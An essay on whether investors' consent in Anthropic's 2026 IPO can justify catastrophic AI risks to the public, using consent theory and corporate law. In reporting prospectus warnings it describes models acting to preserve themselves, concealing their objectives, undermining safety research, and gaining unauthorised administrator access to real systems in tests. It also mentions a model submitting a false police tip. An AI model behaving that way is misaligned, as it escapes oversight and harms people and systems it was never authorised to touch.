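# Frontier AI Risk: What Investors Have Agreed To and What the Public Has Not

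## Who bears which risks from a frontier AI company

In November 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI system Claude, held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all. No company had raised more in an IPO. The buyers knew that they could lose their money. Anthropic had also warned in its prospectus, the document that a company files when it offers shares, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such risks fall on people who bought no shares as well as on people who did. Whether the investors' agreement helps justify the danger to everyone else is partly a question about the ethics of consent and partly one about company law and safety regulation.

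### What the investors bought

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Its owner gains if the company prospers, can sell the share at the market price, and usually gets a vote on some of the company's decisions. A company that needs money can borrow it or create and sell new shares. Anthropic needed a great deal of money because it had signed leases and other deals that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Some of that computing power serves customers and some trains more capable systems, so the investors' money partly funds the activity that the warning was about.

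Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, and existing holders sold the rest. The banks that ran the offering then used an option to buy another 147 million. At the closing, Anthropic (2026) put the total at 1.127 billion shares and about $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. An ordinary investor who has bought shares on Nasdaq since then has paid a previous owner, so Anthropic received none of that money.

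An investor who bought ten shares in the offering paid $830. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), which made the ten shares worth about $972. If Anthropic fails, the investor loses the $830 and owes nothing more, because limited liability caps a shareholder's loss at the price of the shares.

The ten shares also carry ten votes, which have little influence. At the offering price, the whole company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the original 980 million shares are a little over 5 percent of it. Ownership is also only loosely tied to control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. A separate trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects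 a majority of the board.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. The directors must therefore consider the interests of people outside the company, but they do not need those people's agreement.

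### Two groups and two kinds of loss

Anthropic is one of a few frontier AI developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A single general-purpose system can write software, summarise a contract and plan an experiment, whereas older AI programs did one job, such as recognising faces. The problem is wider than Anthropic, though its offering is the clearest case so far. SpaceX, which has an AI business, raised about $75 billion in its own IPO in June 2026, and OpenAI does not plan to go public before 2027.

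A catastrophic risk is a chance of mass death or comparable irreversible harm, up to human extinction. Someone might use an AI system to make a biological weapon, or a system might act on its own in ways that nobody intended and nobody can stop. Anthropic's warning was more guarded than its six most quoted words suggest. In the full sentence, which appears in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company gave no probability. It wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised such concerns, and it made the danger conditional on a lack of appropriate safeguards.

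A developer imposes a risk on people when it exposes them to a chance of harm, so a company that trains a dangerous system has imposed a risk even if nothing goes wrong. The table shows which losses each group faces from a frontier AI developer and whether the group has agreed to that risk.

| | Money put into the company | Life and livelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Investors** | They face this loss, up to the price of their shares. They agreed to it by buying. | They face this loss, as members of the public. It is open to dispute whether buying shares counts as agreeing to it, even for themselves. |
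| **Everyone else** | They do not face this loss, because they put no money in. | They face this loss. They have done nothing comparable to buying a share, and it is open to dispute whether they have agreed in some other way. |

Financial loss is the simplest case because the investors who face it have accepted it. US law builds on this acceptance of risk. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, defended the disclosure rules by saying they let people "understand if they want to participate" (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026).

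Investors also face the physical risk, since an engineered virus could infect them like anyone else, but buying shares did not expose them to it. Someone who owns ten shares is in almost exactly as much danger as a neighbour who owns none. Skydiving is different, because the person who accepts the danger would otherwise not be in it. An investor who sells their shares ends their financial risk the same day but still faces the same physical risk.

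The world has more than 8.2 billion people. Even if each of the 1.127 billion shares had gone to a different person, more than six people in seven would have bought nothing in the offering. The true proportion is much higher, since most buyers take more than one share.

The table leaves out the gains, which divide less neatly between shareholders and the public. Profits go to shareholders. But Anthropic told investors that AI, if people manage it well, could speed up science and bring cures for major diseases within reach, which would also benefit people who own no shares. A defender of the company can fairly reply that the public is being offered something in return for the risk. However, nobody asked the public whether it would accept this exchange, so the offer does not amount to an agreement.

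A frontier AI company's share price can't measure the danger of the worst outcomes, so worried investors can't use it to make the company pay for that danger. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) treated extinction as a puzzle for the lawyers who draft risk warnings, but it is equally a puzzle for investors. The belief that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone gives an investor no financial reason to prefer another company's shares, or government bonds, because all of these would become worthless together. Smaller disasters can affect the share price, since they could lead to lawsuits and new regulation that cut into profits.

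### How large the risk might be

Some of the highest estimates of the probability that AI destroys humanity come from people who work for its developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts it at 10 to 25 percent, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," he wrote of the two companies. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities.) According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the companies' safety work is inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he did not accuse either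 company of faking it. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop this kind of technology. This second point is a complaint about consent, because the gamble he describes risks the lives of people who have not agreed to it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research into making AI systems act as people intend, known as alignment science, replied the next day that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns*, 2026).

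In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke argues that the researchers' belief is sincere and that many AI researchers have held it since long before there were shares to sell. Many readers doubted their sincerity, and Goedecke recounts that some took the statements for a campaign to promote regulation or an attempt to push up share prices. Goedecke's view seems right, but sincerity is only weak evidence of accuracy. These are personal judgements about an unprecedented event, and no one has a track record in forecasting it.

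Surveys of larger groups give lower figures for extinction. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent.

In the most detailed recent exercise, which covers a broader class of harm, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method: over three rounds, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. Assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic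 outcome within five years. The highest figure, 21.5 percent, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and spreading copies of themselves. When the panel assumed practical safety measures, five risks stayed above 10 percent, including inequality and unemployment, which threaten people's livelihoods more than their lives.

The 21.5 percent figure includes catastrophes less severe than extinction or mass death. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The second threshold is far easier to reach. $100 billion is about 6 percent of Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day of trading. The 24 risks overlap, so adding up their probabilities would count some disasters twice. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe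 and warn against treating them as real-world frequencies.

The panel also judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to these risks, but gave the most responsibility for dealing with them to general-purpose AI developers and governments. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard, the economists' term for when those who control a risk do not bear its full consequences.

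Many people reject the high estimates altogether. Some researchers put the chance of extinction at effectively zero because they don't expect the leap in capability that the warnings assume. The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar argument in his essay *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September 2026, the Associated Press reported.

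These numbers are all estimates for AI as a whole, so an investor deciding whether to buy shares can't use them to work out how much of the danger Anthropic adds. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic race because they think no rival would act as responsibly. If they are right, the company's existence might lower the total risk, and the money that keeps it at the front would do some good. But it isn't obvious that they are right, and if they are wrong, each well-funded competitor makes the race faster and the total risk higher.

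The question of consent is worth asking even at 3 percent, the lowest of the numerical estimates here. At that probability, the expected loss is about 250 million lives with today's population, and nearly all of those people bought no shares. If the true probability is effectively zero, there is no catastrophic risk to consent to.

Consent is an act by which a person waives a claim of their own, so that something that would have wronged them no longer does. How much the investors' agreement can justify depends on whether their consent covers risks to other people as well as to their own stakes, and on whether buying shares can amount to consenting to endanger others. These questions could have different answers. An investor may be unable to accept a risk on a neighbour's behalf and yet have agreed to help a company impose it. In that case, the purchase would do nothing to excuse the company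 and might make the investor accountable too.

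## Whose claims a person's consent can waive

Suppose Ana owns a laptop and Ben wants to use it. Ben owes Ana a duty to leave it alone, which philosophers also describe by saying that Ana has a claim against him. If Ana tells him he can use it, she waives her claim and his duty ends, so he no longer wrongs her by using the laptop.

Now suppose a colleague, Carla, rather than Ana, tells Ben to go ahead. If Ben reasonably thinks the laptop is Carla's, he has an excuse, but Ana still has her claim. The main argument against relying on investors' consent is that investors are in Carla's position. They can agree to what happens to their own money, and perhaps to their own bodies, but not to what happens to anyone else.

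### How consent removes a claim

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished several things people call "rights", including claims and powers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* defines the terms, one person has a claim that another do something if and only if the other owes them a duty to do it. A person has a power if they can change their own or someone else's claims and duties. Ana has a claim that Ben stay away from the laptop and a power to waive that claim. Carla has no power over Ana's claim, so in Hohfeld's terms Ana has an immunity against Carla.

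Some claims come from a contract with a particular person, such as an employee's claim to wages. Others hold against everyone and need no contract. For example, even people who have never met a child have a duty not to abuse that child. A person's claim that others not kill or injure them also holds against everyone, so a frontier AI developer can owe duties to people who have never heard of it.

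In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (1996) compared consenting with promising. A promise creates an obligation for the person who makes it, while consent creates a right for someone else. Both seemed magical to her because a mere decision changes what people may do. In her review of Peter Westen's *The Logic of Consent*, she wrote that consent can turn a trespass into a dinner party.

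An act can still be wrong after consent has removed one person's claim against it. If Ben uses Ana's laptop with her permission to send threats to a neighbour, he still wrongs the neighbour. In *The Normative Force of Consent*, Hurd (2024) accepts that consent may not be enough to make an act moral.

The legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria* means that a willing person suffers no wrong. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, explained it in *Harm to Self* (1986) by distinguishing harm as a setback to someone's interests from harm as a violation of their rights. An investor who loses money on shares has suffered a setback, but the loss violates no right if the investor freely accepted that risk. Feinberg put the maxim as "one cannot be wronged by that to which one consents". The person who consents and the person who is not wronged are the same, so the maxim doesn't support the idea that Carla's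 consent could waive Ana's claims.

The maxim may be too strong even for a person's own claims. *The Volenti Maxim* (2020) argues that some duties aren't sensitive to consent, so even valid consent doesn't release others from them. Similarly, courts in most legal systems won't enforce an agreement to become a slave or to let someone kill you, as Simmons points out in *Consent* (1998).

### What makes consent valid

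Tom Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* defines valid consent as consent that releases someone from a duty. A nod or a signature does not always do this. Medical ethics has the most developed account of when consent is valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the person must be competent to decide, decide voluntarily and have adequate information.

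Dougherty, a philosopher who specialises in consent, gives a case in which each of these conditions fails:

- **Competence.** A physician gives a patient a sedative that makes people think less clearly and worry less about risks. Because of the drug, the patient agrees to an operation.
- **Voluntariness.** An officer threatens an innocent person with imprisonment unless they take part in a research study.
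- **Information.** A physician doesn't mention that removing a patient's prostate will make him sterile. The patient, who is unwilling to become sterile, signs the form.

Dougherty explains all three failures with one principle. People who ask for consent often have a duty to put the other person in a good position to decide. If they break that duty and the other person agrees because of the breach, they can't use the agreement to justify what they do next.

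Philosophers disagree about how much the person must understand. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, note that participants in clinical research often poorly understand what researchers tell them, including the expected risks. On the standard view, those participants did not give valid consent. Millum and Bromwich defend a much less demanding requirement, which Dougherty quotes: the participant must know that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to.

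Valid consent also has a scope, which *The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty 2021) defines as the range of actions it permits. In a review of the book, Woodard imagines letting a friend stay in her summer house. The friend may sleep there, but it is less clear whether the friend may bring a partner or a dog. The owner can settle this by widening the permission, but she can't let the dog into the neighbour's garden, because the claim to keep dogs out of it belongs to the neighbour.

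### The argument about investors

The same limit applies to a share offering. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Consent waives a claim only if the person who consents holds that claim or has authority over it.
2. Each person whom a frontier AI developer endangers holds their own claim that the developer not endanger them.
3. Investors have no authority over the claims of people who have not invested.
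4. Therefore, investors' consent leaves those people's claims in place.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Premise 1 fits both main theories of what rights are for. Will theorists think a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, and Ana would not have that control if a stranger could waive her claim. Interest theorists think rights serve the holder's interests. A stranger has no particular reason to protect those interests and, like an investor, may profit from ignoring them.

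A common defence of free markets seems to need a stronger claim than premise 1 allows. If a market consists only of "capitalist acts between consenting adults", and the maxim that a willing person suffers no wrong is true, markets seem to wrong nobody. Goodin, in *Volenti goes to market*, objects that this defence takes the maxim out of its context, which is lawsuits between two parties, where a judge can largely ignore wrongs that involve anyone else. The parties to Anthropic's offering were consenting adults, but its warning about "risks to humanity" concerned billions of people who took no part in it.

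One person's claim can depend on another's decision. A lease, for instance, may give a tenant a claim that no visitor use the roof unless the landlord agrees. The landlord's agreement then ends the claim, but only because the lease made the claim conditional on it. It is hard to believe that anyone's claim against a company that endangers their life ends when the company's investors agree to the danger.

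Premise 2 is more open to dispute. Drivers endanger pedestrians every day without asking them, so perhaps people have no claim against some risks, or only a claim that others take reasonable care. If that is true of frontier AI, the developer needs neither the public's consent to the danger nor the investors', so the objection gives no reason to treat the investors' agreement as a substitute for the public's.

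The claim against a catastrophe may also belong to the public as a whole. Criminal law has a similar idea. *A Question on Consent* (Wright, 2006), a message to a tort-law discussion list, explains that a crime is a wrong to the public while a tort (a civil wrong, such as battery) is a wrong to an individual, and that an individual can consent only to a tort. A shared claim would be no easier for investors to waive, since they are a small part of the public.

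Some of the people with claims may not exist yet. Feinberg argues that a person can suffer harm from something that happened before their conception, if someone deliberately or negligently started a chain of events that later injured them. An engineered virus that persisted for decades could injure people in this way, and nobody can ask them for their consent now. (People who would never be born because of human extinction are a harder case, since there would be nobody to hold the claim.)

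If premises 1 and 2 hold, adding more investors never waives the claims of people who haven't invested. If 99 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people bought shares, the other 82 million would have the same claims as before. A strong enough reason can sometimes outweigh those claims, but the developer would have to give that reason, and its investors' agreement would not count as one.

### How a drug trial keeps the two kinds of risk apart

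Medical research already separates consent to financial risk from consent to physical risk. Suppose a company spends $50 million on a trial of a new heart drug. The company and its shareholders accept that they may lose the money, but this does not commit any patient to taking the drug. Each patient has to agree individually, after hearing about the risks, and can leave the trial at any point. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments, described the voluntary consent of the human subject as "absolutely essential". If the company's finance director wants to take the drug as a volunteer, she has to sign the same form as everyone else, because approving the budget did not count as consent to the physical risk.

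According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, US rules allow some studies without participants' consent if the risk is minimal. Many physicians also defend emergency medicine trials without consent when there is no time to ask the patient or the family. These exceptions depend on the size of the risk or the difficulty of asking, not on the sponsor's willingness to lose money.

The comparison with frontier AI is imperfect because a patient can avoid a trial's risks by refusing to take part, while a person who objects to an AI system would still be exposed to a global catastrophe. Giving everyone a patient's right to refuse would let one objector stop frontier AI development. That may be a reason to accept something weaker than individual consent from the public, but it isn't a reason to ask investors instead.

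### When one person can waive another's claim

Premise 3 still needs defending, because some people have authority over others' claims. A parent who signs a consent form waives a child's claim against the surgeon. The parent has this authority because the child can't yet decide and somebody has to. Similarly, when an adult patient loses the capacity to decide, the decision can pass to a proxy or be settled by instructions the patient wrote in advance.

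A guardian has narrower authority over a child's claims than people have over their own. *The Scope of Consent*, a paper with the same title as Dougherty's book, calls ordinary consent "radically discretionary", meaning that people may consent for bad reasons, on a whim or to impress a boss. A guardian has to decide for the child's benefit. Shareholders have no comparable duty to the public, and most of the public are adults who can decide for themselves.

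An investor with young children is the closest to an exception, because a parent has authority over some of a child's claims. But buying shares is not a decision on a child's behalf. Even if it were, a parent who accepted a danger to a child for the parent's own profit would be abusing that authority.

Some critics of Western medical ethics would give families more power than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "supposedly Confucian" alternative in which the family decides about a patient's care, because its members know the patient well and several people may judge better than one. On this view, the family can waive a claim that belongs to the patient. But the family is close to the patient, and shareholders have no such closeness to the public.

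Elected representatives can bind far more people than a guardian can. A legislature may allow a chemical plant near a town even though some residents voted against every member of the majority. Its authority depends on the residents' votes, its public duties and the residents' ability to remove it at the next election. That authority is also limited, and the US Congress has no power to make citizens kneel before a cross every day. Shareholders don't represent the public in this way, because they buy their position and the public can't vote them out. A government might be able to agree to AI risks on its citizens' behalf, but that would be the government's decision, not the investors'.

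The members of an association can bind one another by voting. If the owners of a block of flats vote to replace the roof, an owner who voted against it may still have to pay a share, because each owner accepted majority voting when they bought their flat. But the owners can't vote to charge the people across the street.

Shareholders belong to an association of this kind. Anyone who buys Anthropic shares accepts that the founders can outvote everyone else on general matters. A majority might, for instance, approve a merger that changes what every shareholder owns. But the public has never joined the association, so a shareholder vote can't waive the public's claims. Investors can't give the company that power by authorising it to act for them either, because nobody can pass on a power they don't have.

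### What investors agree to for themselves

Investors can waive their own claims, but whether buying shares waives their claim not to be physically endangered depends on the scope of their consent. Woodard sets out three accounts of what determines that scope.

On the first account, consent covers what the person intends to permit. A typical buyer intends to exchange money for part of a company and probably never thinks about releasing Anthropic from a duty not to kill them. On the second account, consent covers what the person successfully communicates. Someone who buys through a broker communicates nothing to Anthropic about which bodily risks they will accept.

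Dougherty defends the third account, which relies on the evidence that both sides should reasonably accept, including social conventions and anything the recipient had a duty to find out. Private thoughts matter less, so if Woodard says "Please, bring your dog!" while imagining a golden retriever, her friend may bring a Labrador. By convention, buying a share means accepting that its price may fall. The evidence also has to be stronger when a misunderstanding would have worse consequences, which here could include death.

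Woodard objects that Dougherty's test is very hard to apply, because it requires people to weigh conventions, context and the burden of asking further questions. That is a serious problem in close cases, but the ordinary share purchase isn't one, since on all three accounts the buyer has agreed only to the financial risk. Anyone who claimed that the buyer had also agreed to physical risk would have trouble meeting even the minimal requirement that Millum and Bromwich defend, because most buyers don't know that they are consenting to anything physical.

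Knowing about a danger is different from agreeing to it. The best evidence for a wider scope, the warning in Anthropic's prospectus, shows only that investors who read it before buying knew about the danger. Dougherty borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, in which officials dig up hazardous waste to move it and a pedestrian who takes a shortcut through the site gets hurt. If the officials publicised the danger and took reasonable precautions, the pedestrian's choice affects who is responsible. But a resident next door might read the same warning and stay at home. If the wind then blows the waste into the resident's garden, the officials can't defend themselves by pointing to the warning, even if the resident lent them money for the digging. An investor in a frontier AI company is in much the same position as that resident.

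An investor could close the gap by agreeing explicitly. Suppose a competent, well-informed shareholder, under no pressure, writes to Anthropic to say that they accept the risk to their own life. Hurd warns that accepting a risk is akin to consent but needs a different analysis, and this shareholder indeed doesn't want the harm. Still, people accept risks to their lives when they climb or have surgery, and it would be odd to say that Anthropic wrongs this shareholder by exposing them to the risk they accepted.

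It is less clear that the letter could bind the shareholder permanently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who has agreed to sell a car can't take the agreement back, but a patient can usually withdraw consent to an invasive procedure. People may even be unable to give up their right to leave a clinical trial. If the shareholder changed their mind, their claim would presumably return, but Anthropic could not remove them from the danger without making its systems safer for everyone.

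Ordinary investors, who have written no such letter, may have given up only their standing to complain, rather than a claim. Hurd describes two accounts on which consent only stops the person who gave it from complaining later, even if the act is still seriously wrong. Similarly, investors who helped pay for dangerous work and hoped to profit from it might be badly placed to complain about it, but their neighbours who own no shares could still make the same complaint.

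## What investors are told and who actually agrees

US law is designed to make investors aware of the risk to their money before they accept it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates US share markets. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which must include "risk factors", the main things that make the shares risky to buy. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and set its share price on 18 November, so buyers had just over three weeks to read it.

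### How a prospectus resembles a consent form

A prospectus works roughly like a medical consent form, in that the side that knows more has to describe the risks before the other side commits itself. US courts decide what a prospectus must include by asking whether reasonable investors would consider a fact important to their decision, and in many states they ask much the same about reasonable patients. Dougherty's physician, who didn't mention that an operation would make the patient sterile, can't rely on the patient's signature. Similarly, if a company leaves an important fact out of its prospectus, buyers who lose money can sue.

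Nobody has to judge whether the shares are worth the risk. In the US, an ethics committee must find the risks of most drug trials reasonable in relation to the benefits before researchers can recruit patients, but the SEC makes no such finding about shares. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic states that no regulator has approved the shares or vouched for the document's accuracy or adequacy, and that it is a crime to claim otherwise.

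Nobody has to check that the buyer understands the warnings. At 240 words a minute, Anthropic's risk factors take almost five hours to read. The length partly protects the company, because a buyer can't easily sue over a danger the company disclosed.

The most important difference between investor disclosure and surgical consent is who faces the danger. The patient who signs a surgical consent form is the one who will undergo the operation, but most of the people a rogue AI system could kill are not buying shares. A company can fully comply with the disclosure rules without telling those people anything.

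### What Anthropic warned about

The risk factors in Anthropic's filing run to about 69,800 words, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Meta's ran to 15,600, and those of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, to 50,400. Many of the warnings are ordinary, such as that Anthropic might lose key staff or pay for computing power it turns out not to need.

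Others concern loss of control. Anthropic wrote that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", as ABC News reported. It said this could happen if a system's aims did not match human intentions, if its developers specified its objective badly, or if it acted to preserve itself. It conceded that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around some of them.

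The warnings about oversight are more specific. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and research, including its safety research. A misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developers') could therefore undermine the work meant to detect it, or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Nolan reported that Anthropic also told buyers its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".

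Some of the risks had already materialised. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. In one case, a model found a password and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more login details, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

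Anthropic added another warning on 2 November, just over two weeks before it priced the shares. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of self-imposed rules on which safeguards more capable models require. Anthropic said it might imminently reach one of the policy's thresholds, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

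Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic played the danger down despite the filing's length. He notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, saying "Concerns have been raised". He thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. The complaint has force because Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. A surgeon who privately thought an operation was that likely to kill the patient could not write "concerns have been raised" on the consent form and treat the signature as informed consent.

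Unlike that patient, an investor is deciding where to put money, and extinction would wipe out every investment alike. The missing number therefore barely weakens investors' consent to financial risk, but it does make the prospectus poor evidence that they accepted a danger to their lives.

### How harm to others becomes a cost to the company

Risk factors describe risks to the investment, so harm to other people appears in them mainly as a possible expense. Anthropic, for instance, warned that its models might improve faster than its safety measures, leading to safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm that "could adversely affect our business" (Ortutay). If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the deaths would be relevant to the risk factors because the victims' families might sue, governments might restrict the company and customers might leave. Anthropic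 also raised another financial risk in the filing, that no insurer could cover a catastrophe.

Anthropic uses this format because SEC rules require companies to disclose what makes their shares risky. Elsewhere in the filing, the founders write that they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

SpaceX, which sells the AI chatbot Grok, used the same approach. Its risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, compared with 93 of 335 for Anthropic. SpaceX warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes might produce sexual images of people who had not agreed to them. It listed this alongside damage to its own reputation and said the modes could attract regulators and lawsuits, presenting harm to the people depicted only as a risk to shareholders.

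OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare, but in the agreement for its earlier for-profit subsidiary, it warned investors that they might lose everything and that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". It also said that nobody could be sure what role money would play once AI matched human abilities in general. OpenAI has since replaced that arrangement with a public benefit corporation that issues ordinary shares.

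An investor who took the advice would have had less reason to complain about a loss. But people can donate only what belongs to them, so an investor's generous motive gives OpenAI no more permission to endanger anyone else than a selfish one would.

### A risk statement for everyone else

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, has proposed that companies write a "Public Risk Statement" in addition to the prospectus (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). It would describe the harm a company's products could do to people other than its investors.

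He would start from a register of AI harms that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Its 103 entries come from investigations, court cases, news stories and technical reports, and they record who was harmed and whether a remedy exists. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor who lost skills after relying too heavily on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content.

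Chakravorti found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of human skills. The statement he proposes would have to specify who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Readers could check such claims against what happens in a hospital or an office, which is harder to do with a vague statement like "concerns have been raised".

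Chakravorti's examples fit the proposal imperfectly because they show what AI in general has done to people, while a company can answer only for its own systems. Anthropic's own cases include the four models' break-ins and a July 2026 incident in which, according to Philadelphia police, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation. Chakravorti also concentrates on harms that have already happened to identifiable people. A statement about catastrophic risk would need different information, such as the company's own probability estimates, the evidence behind them and the results that would make it stop.

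This information would help people who can't decline the risk take some precautions. For example, a hospital that learns that AI models can use stray passwords to take over a network can change its passwords. Anyone acting alone can do much less about an engineered virus.

Disclosure also gives people arguments to use in politics. After the prospectus appeared, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a letter to Amodei that the risks needed closer examination before public stock markets became tied to them, as Direct Message News reported in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). She also called on Congress to put safeguards on advanced AI development. The disclosure gave Warren an argument but no power to stop the offering, which went ahead three weeks later.

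Injured people could use a company's public statement in court to help show that it knew about a danger. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warned investors that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A company required to write a Public Risk Statement would therefore have a reason to keep it vague. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring particular facts, such as test results and incident reports, rather than a general account of the risks.

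US factories have had to report their releases of many toxic chemicals to the public since the late 1980s. Residents who read the reports can lobby, sue or move away, and companies may cut emissions to avoid bad publicity. But being able to look up the quantities doesn't mean residents have consented to the releases. A Public Risk Statement would be useful in the same way, but it wouldn't amount to consent either. Chakravorti doesn't claim it would, and he describes the people in his register as having borne AI's costs "mostly without consent or return".

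### What a shareholder vote can excuse

Besides reading warnings, shareholders can vote to approve what directors do. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, such a vote can have legal force. Directors there owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests before their own.

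Suppose an Anthropic director owned a data centre and the board agreed to rent it. Shareholders might suspect that the company was paying too much. Section 144 of Delaware's corporation code protects the deal from most challenges if shareholders with no personal stake in it approve it by a majority of the votes they cast, knowing the relevant facts and free from coercion. Valid consent in medicine has similar conditions and a similar effect, since in both cases people give up a complaint they could have made.

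The Delaware Supreme Court reasoned similarly about a merger in *Corwin v. KKR* (2015). Once informed shareholders with no conflict of interest had freely approved the deal, judges would not second-guess it unless it amounted to waste, an exchange so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would accept it. A company's charter can also free its directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

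All of these rules concern claims that belong to the company or its shareholders. Suppose every Anthropic shareholder voted to release a model without a safety test, and a criminal then used it to shut down a hospital's computers. The vote might stop shareholders from suing the directors over the resulting fall in the share price. But it would give Anthropic no defence if an injured patient sued for negligence, because the patient didn't vote. The record of the meeting could even help the patient by showing that the company knew about the danger and went ahead. Shareholders also can't authorise the company to break the law for profit, however large their majority.

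### Who can enforce the duty to the public

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation seems to offer the public something better. Section 365 of the Delaware code requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects, who plausibly include anyone an Anthropic model might injure. Investors knew about this duty before they bought, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that it could lead some of them to value the shares less.

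Under the same section, however, directors owe no duty to those people on account of their interests. The directors must take the injured person into account, but that person has no right to make them do so. The standard is also lenient, since a director's balancing decision stands if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it.

Under Section 367, shareholders can sue over the balance only if they together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if it trades on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December, which valued the company at $1.58 trillion, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Two percent of the company was worth about $32 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies. At that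 closing price, it equaled about 16,500 shares. An investor with ten shares would need more than 1,600 others with the same holding to join her.

So investors are the ones who can enforce the directors' duty to weigh the public's interests against investors' own. Some may care enough about the public to sue on its behalf. Others could use the same section to argue that the directors spend too much on safety at the expense of profit.

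Section 366 also requires the company to give its shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives and standards, along with factual information about whether the company met them. The company doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it. The statement is the closest thing in current law to Chakravorti's second document. He thinks Anthropic's disclosures so far describe its efforts rather than its results.

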